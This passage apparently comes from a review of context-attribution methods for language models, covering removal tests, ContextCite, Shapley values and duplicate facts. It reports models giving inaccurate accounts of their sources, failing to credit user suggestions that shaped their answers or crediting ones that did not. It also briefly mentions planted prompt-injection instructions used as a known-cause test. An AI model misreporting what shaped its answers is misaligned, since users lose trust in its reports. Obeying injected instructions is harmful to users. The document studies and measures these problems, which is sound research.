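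Liu and colleagues use a statistical outlier test to pick out sources whose scores are unusually high compared with the others in the same prompt. The test adapts to answers of different lengths, but it has few scores to compare if the prompt contains only two or three sources.

Faizan and Alharthi also set their threshold separately for each prompt, at the median score or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. They note that this flags about half the documents as influential. Each of their HotpotQA questions comes with ten retrieved documents, so the threshold would typically flag about five even if the answer needed only two. In one example they describe, a cited document had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, since merely rewording the output also raises the score. They switched off the removal step when they ran the system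 on all 7,405 questions, so they have no overall rate for how often citations and influence disagree.

### ContextCite and surrogate models

Leave-one-out removes one source at a time and keeps all the others. This can miss sources that matter in combination, such as two passages that contain the same fact. ContextCite removes many sources at once, in random combinations, and estimates from the results how much each one contributed. It introduced the term "context attribution" in 2024 and remains a common point of comparison.

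The method needs an answer and a prompt divided into d sources. It describes each ablation by a list v of ones and zeros, with a one for every source that stays and a zero for every source that goes. The steps are as follows:

1. Draw a number of random lists, in which each source has an even chance of staying.
2. For each list, compute f(v), the probability of the original answer with only the remaining sources in the prompt.
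3. Convert each probability to its logit, log( f / (1 − f) ).
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the list.
5. Read off the weights in the formula as the sources' scores.

The linear formula is the surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the way the language model responds to removals:

logit f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The fit uses the logit because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value. For the obscure bridge, the logit is 2.20 with the passage and −2.20 without it, so an exact fit gives the passage a weight of 4.39. For the famous bridge, the logits are 2.94 and 2.59, and the weight is 0.36.

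In one of the examples, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, since infinitely many combinations would fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for the total size of the weights:

minimise Σ (measured logit − predicted logit)² + λ × Σ |wⱼ|

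The penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes most weights to exactly zero. This works if most sources contribute nothing, and the researchers found that a statement usually had only a handful of relevant sentences, even when the text was long. In theory, the number of ablations required grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had most of the influence. The measured logits fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or absent. Removing both lowered the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, as a linear formula requires.

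The size of a weight means little unless you know which answer it belongs to. The highest weight was 34.3 for a long sentence in a news summary, but 0.04 for a one-sentence reply naming an Australian politician's party. The second weight may be low because the model already knew the party, or because several sentences mentioned it.

### How well the scores predict removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The top-k drop removes the k highest-scoring sources together and measures the fall in the answer's log-probability:

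top-k drop = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without the top k sources)

A larger drop in the answer's probability means that the method found sources that matter more. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. Researchers remove new random sets of sources, predict the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, and compare the predictions with the measured probabilities. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, so it is 1 if the scores put all the removals in the right order and around 0 if they are no better than chance.

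The ContextCite evaluation used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summarization, with responses from Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. ContextCite's LDS was high across all three. With 32 ablations, it matched or beat the alternatives, which included leave-one-out, the model's attention weights, and the similarity in meaning between source and statement. More ablations, up to 256, could improve it. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may fail on another. A smaller test of ContextCite on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

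Leave-one-out directly measures how much removing each source affects the answer, so no method can beat it at finding the single source whose removal affects the answer most. ContextCite comes close with 32 runs instead of one per sentence. It can do better than leave-one-out at finding larger groups of sources, because it uses runs in which several sources are removed together.

Both measures use removal to judge a method based on removal, so good results show only that the scores predict the effects of removing sources. Planting an instruction in the prompt that takes over the answer provides a test where the cause is known. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% and 85% of two sets of about 20 attacks on Phi-3-mini.

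Users can also check how well the linear surrogate fits a particular answer by leaving a few ablations out of the fit and testing whether the surrogate predicts their results. If it doesn't, it is a poor description of how the model used that prompt, and its weights are of little use.

### Shapley values

When an answer needs two documents together, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Suppose one document reports that an obscure bridge opened the year after a flood, and another gives the date of the flood. The model gives the right year with probability 0.90 if it has both documents and 0.10 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each document a score of 2.20, because removing either one lowers the log-probability of the right year by that amount. The scores add up to 4.39, although the two documents together raised the log-probability by only 2.20.

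Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, remove this double counting. Let g(S) be the log-probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the sources in the set S. The value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other sources, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The second bracket is the gain from adding source i to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. The formula thus averages a source's contribution over every order in which someone could add the sources to the prompt. Either flood document adds nothing if it comes first and 2.20 if it comes second, so each has a value of 1.10, and the values add up to the total gain.

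An exact calculation needs every possible combination of sources, about 3 × 10²⁹ of them for 98 sentences. Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation, fits a linear surrogate to a sample of combinations, much as ContextCite does, but gives more weight to those that remove almost nothing or almost everything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's even weighting picked out sources with a larger top-k drop, especially with few ablations. This is a fair reason to prefer ContextCite for finding the most important sources, but weaker evidence that it divides credit better, since the top-k drop doesn't measure that.

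### Methods since ContextCite

A ContextCite surrogate applies to only one answer, so each new answer needs new ablations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method whose surrogate can be reused for other answers. AT2 uses the attention weights described in the previous section. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and some heads' weights indicate an answer's sources much better than others. For a question about field goal lengths, one head of Phi-3.5-mini concentrated its weights on the three distances in the text, while two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated words.

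AT2 learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a source is a weighted sum over all of them:

score(s) = Σ θ_h × (attention that head h gives to s while the model writes the answer)

The researchers fit the coefficients θ by running ablations on a set of training examples and choosing the values that best predict the results. Scoring a new answer then requires only the attention weights. They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that run many ablations for every answer. AT2 works only for someone who can read the model's internal weights, which excludes most commercial models. Its scores are predictions of what removal would do, so it is still worth checking an important attribution by actually removing the source.

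*TracLLM* (2025) addresses very long prompts, where Shapley-type methods become slow or inaccurate. It searches to narrow down the texts worth scoring and combines several sets of contribution scores to reduce noise.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite, TracLLM, AttriBoT's approximation to leave-one-out, and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar examples. They did not include AT2. They looked at how often the model answered correctly, rather than at the probability of the original answer. They measured what share of the full prompt's benefit remained when they gave the model only the top-scoring sources, and what share was lost when they removed those sources from the full prompt. The table shows the geometric mean of the two shares for Llama-3-8B.

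| Method | Top source | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

A different method leads in each column, so the results don't single out a best one. Some of the differences are probably noise, because removing TracLLM's top source eliminated 75% of the benefit, while removing its top two eliminated only 38%. It helps to run both tests because a source can be enough for the answer without being necessary, if other passages offer the same information. For example, TokenShapley's top source preserved 46% of the benefit on its own, but removing it eliminated only 6%.

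### Altering a source instead of removing it

A tester can also change a source instead of deleting it. For example, if a passage about a bridge gives the year 1931, the tester can change it to 1928 and recompute the answer. If the model now answers 1928, the year came from the passage. If it still answers 1931, the year came from its parametric knowledge or another source. This method keeps the prompt's length and structure the same, and the result is easy to interpret because the model is unlikely to answer 1928 by chance.

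Altering a passage can also give a different result from removing it. In experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, the sentence naming Paris as the capital of France was non-influential by the removal test. But when the sentence named Tokyo instead, the models followed their instructions to trust the document and answered "Tokyo".

Zhou and colleagues asked untrained Qwen3-8B 500 trivia questions four times each without help, and it answered 341 of them correctly at least three times. A correct suggestion cannot count as influential on these 341 questions, because the model already gives that answer too often. When the researchers suggested a wrong answer to the same questions, the suggestion was influential in 37 cases.

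The test for whole passages used FaithEval, a set of science questions with passages written to argue for a false answer. The questions are multiple-choice, so checking whether the model adopted the passage's answer requires no judgement about wording. But altered text does not always have an effect. On 46 questions with misinformation among the retrieved documents, the false documents were influential in only five to eight.

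An alteration test measures whether the model's answer would change to match the source if the source were changed. This is closer to Wallat and colleagues' idea of faithfulness than removal is, since it can detect a model that takes the year from the passage even though it could have answered from memory. But the alteration creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory, and the model may handle a conflicting passage differently from one that agrees. A model that answers from memory unless a document contradicts it would follow the altered year without having used the original one. Removal is the relevant test for whether the model's agreement with a user counts as a second opinion, because it shows what the model would have answered without the user's suggestion.

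## When removing a source gives a misleading result

Even a carefully run removal test can mislead. If the prompt contains the same fact twice, or if the model can produce it without the source, a source can score near zero although the answer is based on the source's content. An irrelevant source can score high because deleting it disturbed the rest of the prompt, or because two runs differed by chance. In agents, which search several times before they answer, the score can be too low or too high.

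### Duplicate and jointly needed passages

Suppose the prompt for the obscure bridge contains two passages, and each gives the opening year. The model gives the right year with probability 0.90 if it has either passage or both, and with probability 0.10 if it has neither. Removing one passage changes nothing because the other is still there, so leave-one-out scores both passages 0. Yet removing both lowers the probability by 0.80. (The scores here are differences in probability, without logarithms, to keep the numbers simple.)

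Shapley values average each passage's contribution over every order of adding the passages. Whichever passage comes first adds 0.80 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of 0.40.

Now suppose that the answer needs both passages, as with the two flood documents in the previous section. Leave-one-out gives each passage 0.80, but the Shapley value of each is again 0.40. The table adds two more cases.

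| | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Jointly needed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Each helps separately | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model knows the year | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A Shapley value of 0.40 fits duplicates, jointly needed passages and passages that help separately. A leave-one-out score of 0 fits both duplicates and passages that the model didn't need at all. Neither score alone is enough to identify the case, but together they distinguish all four rows.

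ContextCite's weights have the same weakness as Shapley values. If we fit its linear formula without the penalty to all the combinations in the table, each passage gets a weight of 2.20 whether the passages are duplicates or jointly needed. But with both passages present, the formula overestimates the logit for duplicates (3.30 instead of 2.20) and underestimates it for jointly needed passages (1.10 instead of 2.20). Comparing the formula's predictions with measured ablations can reveal an interaction that the weights don't show.

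The direct way to handle duplicates is to remove sources in pairs as well as one at a time. Ten documents form 45 pairs, which is manageable, but 98 sentences form 4,753, and removing two may not be enough if a fact occurs more than twice. It usually takes less computation to search the prompt for other statements of the same fact and remove them all at once.

### How common duplicates are

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted duplicates in two sets of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one document, a chart on page 7 gives the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections" as 92%. The text on the same page repeats this percentage, as do a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark's answer key lists only the first chart.

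The researchers call another location a strict copy if it gives the same value for the same thing, and a loose copy if it is less precise, such as "about a third" for 33%. In MMLongBench-Doc, whose questions cover whole PDF files, 19.5% of 154 questions had a strict copy of a needed fact outside the locations in the answer key. In MMDocRAG, where each question comes with 15 retrieved passages and images, 28.1% of 196 questions had an item outside the answer key that supplied a needed fact by itself.

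These rates are probably too low. Claude did the annotation, and two human reviewers then checked 60 of the questions. They confirmed most of the copies Claude had found and discovered some it had missed. Correcting for this gives 30% to 33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34% to 36% for MMDocRAG. The correction is imprecise because it rests on 15 questions from each set in which Claude had found no copies. Both reviewers found copies in two of the 15.

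Copies affected 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, which state the same figures in several tables, but only one of 24 about tutorial slides. Search tends to return copies together, because passages that state the same fact match the same question. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, the top five pages from a standard keyword search included both a page from the answer key and a page with a copy.

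### What happens when the copies go too

Yuan and colleagues then tested how copies of a fact affect the result of removing a source. They gave four models six pages per question and covered parts of the pages with grey boxes. For the model that read only text, they replaced the lines with a marker instead. They first masked the location in the answer key, then every copy they knew of. As controls, they used facts whose key wording appeared in only one location. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct.

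| Model | Facts with copies, one location masked | Facts with copies, all known copies masked | Control facts, location masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when one location was masked but became wrong when all the copies were masked. Testing only that one location would have suggested that it had no influence, even though the answer depended on the fact it contained. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers chose questions about facts that had copies, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general.

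The masks did not always work. Before running the models, the researchers decided to count masking as valid if at most 20% of control answers survived it, excluding questions the model could answer without the document. Masking met this threshold for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (14.0%) and the text model (11.6%), but not for InternVL3-8B (20.4%) or GPT-6.1 Sol (28.4%).

Reading the surviving answers showed that the fact was still in the input, for example in a picture or on another page, for 8 of the 11 from InternVL3-8B and 14 of the 19 from GPT-6.1 Sol. Such answers survive both kinds of masking, so they make the effect of copies look smaller. The failed check is therefore a weaker objection to the main finding than it first appears, but it shows how hard it is to remove a fact completely.

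Copies also affected ContextCite, which divided its score among them. In tests on the text model, the block of text from the answer key got about a third of the score it got for control facts, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single control block. A reader who looks only at the top few sources could therefore miss a fact that the answer needed.

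To find copies automatically, Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the region under test, search for blocks that might repeat it, and check each one. Masking the whole set reduced survival from 76–86% to 32–38% on three models. This closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every annotated copy. However, the search found only about half of the pages with copies, short of their 70% target.

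A cruder rule masks every block that contains the key number or phrase. It reduced survival further, to between 8% and 21%, but masked three times the area, and only 27% of the extra blocks were real copies. It also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5% of control facts, compared with 3.3% for the checked search. The cruder rule is a reasonable first step for attributing a single answer. If the answer still survives, the remaining explanations are a paraphrase, a picture or the model's memory.

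### When the model remembers the source

Removing a document from the prompt does not remove what the model learned about it in training. To measure how much difference this makes, Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six commercial models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, whether anyone had already studied a research question. Each was a question that a published paper had answered, with one or two important parts changed, and searches had found no paper that answered the new version.

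The prompt listed four papers, including the one behind the original question. 61% of answers hedged, typically by calling the question partly studied or saying that earlier work had done most of it. When Zyskind replaced only the closest paper with another on the same general topic, the share of hedged answers fell to 33%.

He had separately asked each model, without giving it any documents, to name the work that answered the original question. Replacing the paper reduced hedging by 47 percentage points when the model could not name it, but by only 14 points when it could. Among answers written without the closest paper in the prompt, 81% of those that mentioned it anyway hedged, compared with 17% of those that didn't.

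The Anthropic models had information about most of the replaced papers in memory, and their hedging changed little. It fell by 12 points for Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and rose by 2 for Opus. It fell by about 50 points for each OpenAI model. Memory may explain only part of this difference, because the two companies' models may also differ in how readily they hedge for other reasons.

Zyskind's results on the original questions, which a paper had answered, support the same conclusion within a single model. With the paper in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra reported in all 40 cases that the question had been studied. Without the paper, it reported this for 62% of the 26 questions where it could name the paper and 14% of the 14 where it could not. Claude Sonnet 5.5, also without the paper, did so for 89% of the 28 questions where it could name the paper and 17% of the 12 where it could not.

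If a model learned a paper's content in training, removing the copy in the prompt may not change its answer. This correctly shows that the model did not need that copy, but it misleads anyone who concludes that the paper had no influence. An editor who learns that a paper was wrong might delete it from a search index and find that the model's answers still contain the error.

An answer that names the missing source, or gives details that none of the remaining sources contain, is a clear sign that the model is using memory. The usual check is to ask the question with no documents, but this can miss material that the model recalls only with a cue. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, 19 control answers from GPT-6.1 Sol survived masking. The researchers attributed five of them to the model's recall of the published document, although the model had failed to answer those questions without any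 pages. Altering the source is a useful second check.

### Side effects of deleting text

Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, moves later passages forward and changes which passages are next to each other, any of which could change the answer. To separate these effects from the loss of content, a tester can run a sham deletion, which removes a different passage of similar length that should not matter. If the answer changes after the real deletion but not after the sham, the shorter prompt is unlikely to be the cause.

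Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, used this control on questions from HybridQA, a dataset of tables whose cells link to Wikipedia passages. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview three times on each of three prompts:

- the original prompt;
- the prompt without the linked passage that contained the answer;
- the prompt without another passage, the closest in length that did not contain the answer.

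Removing the linked passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points (95% interval 68.8 to 85.4). Of the 64 questions, 59 had a suitable passage for the sham deletion. On these questions, 96.0% of answers were correct after the sham deletion and 14.7% after the real one.

The model scored 4.0 points higher after the sham deletion than with the original prompt, but the interval for this difference includes zero. Some of the difference may also come from failed calls, which the researchers counted as wrong answers. Of the 24 failed calls, 13 used the original prompt and only three used the sham deletion. Even if every failed call had counted against the main finding, removing the linked passage would have had an effect of at least 73.4 points.

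The size of the effect reflects how the researchers chose the 64 questions. In two earlier comparisons, the model had answered all of them correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it. The new runs confirm that the pattern on these questions was not due to chance, but they don't estimate how much a typical passage matters. In broader comparisons of prompts with and without the linked passage, the difference was between 28.6 and 31.0 points. Those prompts also differed in their other passages, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the linked passage.

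A sham deletion controls only for the properties it shares with the real deletion. Vohra and colleagues matched length but not position, so their control would not reveal an effect of deleting the first passage rather than the fourth. A sham passage can also contain useful background even if it lacks the answer. Testing several shams in different positions would help with both problems but would require more runs.

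Zyskind used a similar control in a test on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. With the full list of related papers, 53.8% of answers hedged. This fell to 42.9% when the closest paper was removed, but was 54.6% when a random, less closely related one was removed instead. The drop therefore came from losing that particular paper, not just from shortening the list.

### Differences due to chance

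Two runs of the same prompt can differ a lot relative to the effect of removing a source. When Zyskind reran the prompt with the full list of papers, the share of hedged answers rose by 6.7 percentage points. Removing the closest paper instead of a random one changed the share by 11.7 points, so comparing runs from different batches could by chance have overstated or understated that effect by more than half.

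Chance matters even more for a single answer. Suppose a model gives a certain year 70% of the time, with or without a passage, and has just given that year. If a tester deletes the passage and reruns the model once, there is a 30% chance that the answer will change and make the passage look influential. Zhou and colleagues' rule counts the passage as influential only if the year appears in at most one of four reruns, which lowers the chance of this mistake to 8.4%.

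The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of sources. If the prompt contains ten such passages and the tester checks each one separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 97% with one rerun per passage and 58% with four. It therefore makes sense to pick out candidates with a few runs and then retest them with fresh runs.

The tester should also rerun the original prompt, because the answer may vary even before any source is removed. Removing a source can also change how much the answer varies. In the experiment by Vohra and colleagues, the model gave the same valid answer in all three runs for 51 of 64 questions with the original prompt, but for only 43 without the linked passage. When answers vary, a single run of the shortened prompt is a poor guide to what the model would usually say.

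Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, but not the problem of near ties.

### Removal in agent loops

An agent reads the results of one search before deciding on the next, so removing an early source can change every later step. The agent may look for a replacement, search for something else or give up. The new answer then reflects both the loss of the source and whatever the agent found instead.

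A tester can avoid this by keeping the record of the agent's searches fixed, deleting the source from it and regenerating only the final answer. But if the agent took notes on the source, or used a fact from it in a later search, that fact is still in the record. The source may then seem to have had no influence, as with a duplicated source, because the information is still available elsewhere. The tester can instead delete the source from the collection and rerun the agent from the start.

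In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) compared answers with and without their sources using Munin, a research assistant that searches a group's own collection of papers. They asked it 50 questions, each with a single source paper in the collection. They then asked the same questions using a copy of the collection without the 49 source papers. Web access was off both times.

| Model running Munin | Correct, papers present | Correct, papers removed | Declined, papers present | Declined, papers removed |
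|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64% | 4% | 30% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54% | 4% | 42% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 4% | 34% | 80% |

These drops are far larger than chance would explain, since two identical runs on a larger set of questions differed by 3.5 points. Munin now declined to answer most of the questions it had answered correctly with the papers (28 of 32, 24 of 27 and 16 of 20 for the three models). Across all three, it still answered five of these questions correctly and got four wrong.

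The answers depended on the papers, but this doesn't mean the models lacked the information. Munin's reading tool has to quote a supporting sentence or report that it found none, which probably discourages the model from answering from memory. Without any tools, the same models correctly answered between 34% and 41% of 199 questions from the same benchmark. The removal test measured the whole system, including its rules about when to decline.

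The experiment also shows how easily an agent can still reach a removed source by another route. Fischer and colleagues turned off web access because the agent could otherwise have found the missing papers online. Munin has one index for whole papers and another for shorter passages from them. An early version of the test removed papers from only the first index, so the agent could still reach their text through the second until the researchers noticed. For the reported runs, they removed the papers from both indexes and checked beforehand that each was in the full collection and absent from the reduced one.

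In another comparison, they turned off web access but left the collection intact. The average number of tool calls per question rose from 7.3 to 10.5 with Qwen3.6 and fell from 6.9 to 5.1 with Qwen3.8. Turning off the web removes tools as well as sources, so this isn't a pure test of source removal. But it suggests that agents respond to missing information in different ways, and that testers should compare search records as well as final answers.

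### What removal shows about internal use

Once repeated runs and a sham deletion have made chance and general disturbance unlikely explanations, a changed answer shows that the original answer depended on the source in that prompt. It doesn't show how the model used the source. The model may have copied a year from it, worked out the year from a flood it mentions, or declined to answer after the deletion because it no longer had a supporting quotation.

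An unchanged answer shows only that the model did not need the source. The model may have ignored the source, or it may have used it even though a copy or its own memory would have been enough. Yuan and colleagues separate three questions: whether the answer depends on a particular location, whether it depends on the fact, and which location the model read. Masking one location tests the first and masking every copy tests the second, but no combination of masks can settle the third. If two passages give the bridge's year, the model could have read either or both, and the probabilities in the first table would be the same.

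Altering one of the years would not settle this, because it would create a conflict that the original prompt did not contain. Determining whether the model used a source internally requires evidence from its internal computations. Even with that evidence, it is hard to tell whether the model used a source or merely had it available, as the cache experiments by Afendulev and colleagues showed.

This limits the use of removal as a standard for judging citations. Faizan and Alharthi call a cited source a "hallucinated citation" if its removal score falls below their threshold, though they warn that a low score does not prove the source had no effect. If a model cited both passages on the obscure bridge, both citations could get this label, even though each passage states the year and the model needed at least one of them.

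A similar problem affects EVICT, a method that withholds an answer if masking the region the model cites leaves the answer unchanged. Yuan and colleagues calculated that if Qwen2.5-VL-7B had always cited the location in the answer key, this rule would have withheld 86% of its correct answers about facts with copies, compared with 16% for control facts. They could not test the rule properly with the model's own citations, because only 18% of the regions it cited overlapped the fact at all.

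Benchmarks can have the same bias. DocAttriBench builds its answer key by masking parts of a page and choosing the part whose removal makes the answer least likely, after filtering out ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of the single-page questions without copies that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, but only 37% of those with copies. Without the benchmark's filtering records, they can't be sure that the filter caused the difference. If it did, the benchmark mostly tests attribution methods on questions where removing a single source works well.

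If a prompt contains a fact twice, removing one copy may leave the answer unchanged even though the answer needs that fact. Researchers who compare self-reports with removal tests may therefore count some citations of such facts as false attributions.

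## How often self-reports agree with removal tests

To compare a self-report with a removal test, sort every source by whether the model credited it and whether it was influential. This gives four groups:

| | Influential | Non-influential |
|---|---|---|
| Credited | Correct credit | False attribution |
| Not credited | Omission | Correctly left out |

Four measures summarise the table:

- omission rate = omissions / all influential sources
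- false-attribution rate = false attributions / all non-influential sources
- balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2
- precision = correct credits / all credits

Suppose that 20 of 100 sources are influential, and that the model credits 16 of these and 40 of the other 80.

| | Influential | Non-influential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Not credited | 4 | 40 | 44 |
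| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The omission rate is 20%, the false-attribution rate is 50%, and balanced accuracy is 0.65. But only 16 of the model's 56 credits are correct, a precision of 29%.

A model that never credits any source would be right about 80 of these 100 sources, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as that of a model that credits every source or credits at random. If influential sources become more common and the two error rates stay the same, balanced accuracy doesn't change, but precision changes a lot. With 80 influential sources, the model would make 64 correct credits and 10 false ones, for a precision of 86%. Someone reading a credit wants to know the precision, but precision measured in one test applies only to prompts where influence is about as common.

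All four measures inherit the errors of the removal test, so copies of a fact in the prompt can distort them too.

### Commercial models and user suggestions

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared the closing lines of answers from eleven commercial models with removal tests. They used 1,708 questions, of which 891 were trivia and 817 came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Each model answered every question twice, once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. The suggestion was the only source in the prompt, so copies could not distort the result. They used four reruns without the suggestion to determine whether it was influential.

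| Model | Influential suggestions | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 270 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 396 | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 266 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 207 | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 237 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 298 | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 126 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
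| Claude Sonnet 5 | 191 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 282 | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 225 | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 184 | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models failed to credit more than two thirds of the suggestions that had determined their answers. GPT-5 mini credited most of the suggestions that had determined its answers, but it credited suggestions that had made no difference almost as often. GPT-5.5 did best but still failed to credit 45% of influential suggestions.

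The published rates also allow a rough estimate of precision, the share of credited suggestions that were influential. Claude Opus 5.5 credited about 13 of its 126 influential suggestions and about 60 of some 3,200 non-influential ones, so its precision was about one in six. Because the rates are rounded, the true figure could be from 13% to 22%. The same calculation gives about 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 18% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for GPT-5 mini.

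Precision is this low mainly because suggestions rarely influenced these models. Depending on the model, 0.6% to 5.9% of wrong suggestions were influential on trivia questions, and 3.1% to 11.8% on misconception questions. If half of all suggestions were influential and Claude Opus 5.5 still credited influential and non-influential suggestions at the same rates, 83% of its credits would be correct. But 48% of the suggestions it left out would also be influential, so an answer of "none" would give the user almost no information.

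Since the trivia questions produced only 16 to 101 influential cases per model, the scores mostly reflect the misconception questions. Some correct answers to those questions have unusual wording, such as "No comment", which a model may give only if someone suggests it. A suggestion can therefore count as influential because it changed the phrasing.

### Answers that agree with the suggestion

A user could ignore the closing line and assume that the answer depended on the suggestion whenever it matches the suggestion. On answers from open models that Zhou and colleagues had trained, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, higher than the closing lines of any commercial model reached. The rule works because a model rarely arrives at one particular wrong answer without the suggestion.

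The matching rule fails when the suggestion is correct. In the 500-question trivia test, untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with a correct suggestion 427 times, excluding 38 questions where its unaided answers were mixed or could not be scored. The answer depended on the suggestion in only 93 of the 427 cases. In the other 334, the model would have given the right answer anyway. Applying the matching rule would attribute all 427 answers to the suggestion, and the user cannot tell the two groups apart from the answers alone.

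When an answer agreed with the suggestion, a closing line could add information the user cannot already see. On these answers, the commercial models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows how often they credited the suggestion.

| | Correct suggestion, influential | Correct suggestion, non-influential | Wrong suggestion, influential | Wrong suggestion, non-influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
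| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 21% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 63% | 83% | 79% |
| Nine other models | 13% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

In every row, the models credited wrong suggestions more often than correct ones, even when the suggestions had the same effect on the answer. The self-reports may depend on the model's confidence in the answer, or on how much the answer differs from what the model learned in training, as well as on whether the model needed the suggestion, but the data are not enough to tell.

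When GPT-5 mini gave a different answer from the user's, it still credited 70% of the user's correct suggestions and 65% of the wrong ones. GPT-5.5 credited 39% and 22%, respectively. The removal rule counts all of these as false attributions, although some of the suggestions may have prompted a correction. Even if they did, GPT-5 mini's attributions would still be unreliable, because it also barely distinguished influential from non-influential suggestions when it agreed with the user.

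### Checks on the scoring

Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether each closing line credited the suggestion. Two human annotators labelled 87 lines and agreed with its judgments on 97.7% and 94.3% of them. Only 23 of those lines came from commercial models, and agreement on these was 96% and 91%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also judged its own lines, but it ranked last, so favouritism is not a concern.

The models followed the format, with a readable closing line in at least 98.9% of responses. Among agreeing answers whose closing line named nothing, the judge found that the model disclosed its reliance elsewhere in only 0% to 3% of influential cases. Counting these disclosures changed no model's balanced accuracy by more than 0.03.

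The influence labels contain some noise because they are based on four reruns. In simulations with open models, a report that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score 0.95 to 0.97 against labels from fresh reruns, and 0.89 to 0.95 on agreeing answers. This noise is too small to explain scores between 0.50 and 0.66.

This test does not show whether Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol reports its influential sources more often, because the likely ranges for their true rates overlap. The 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 represents about 13 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 6% and 17%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the range is about 12% to 23%.

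### The same answer from different kinds of source

How often a model credits a source depends heavily on the kind of source. Zhou and colleagues gave untrained Qwen3-8B 105 trivia questions, with the same suggested answers presented in six forms. They also tested it on FaithEval's misleading science passages.

| Source | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0% | 1% |
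| Another AI system's answer | 16% | 4% |
| Note in the system prompt | 29% | 6% |
| Tag in the question's metadata | 55% | 52% |
| User who claims to be a professor | 89% | 52% |
| Search result from a tool | 94% | 49% |
| FaithEval passage | 98% | 65% |

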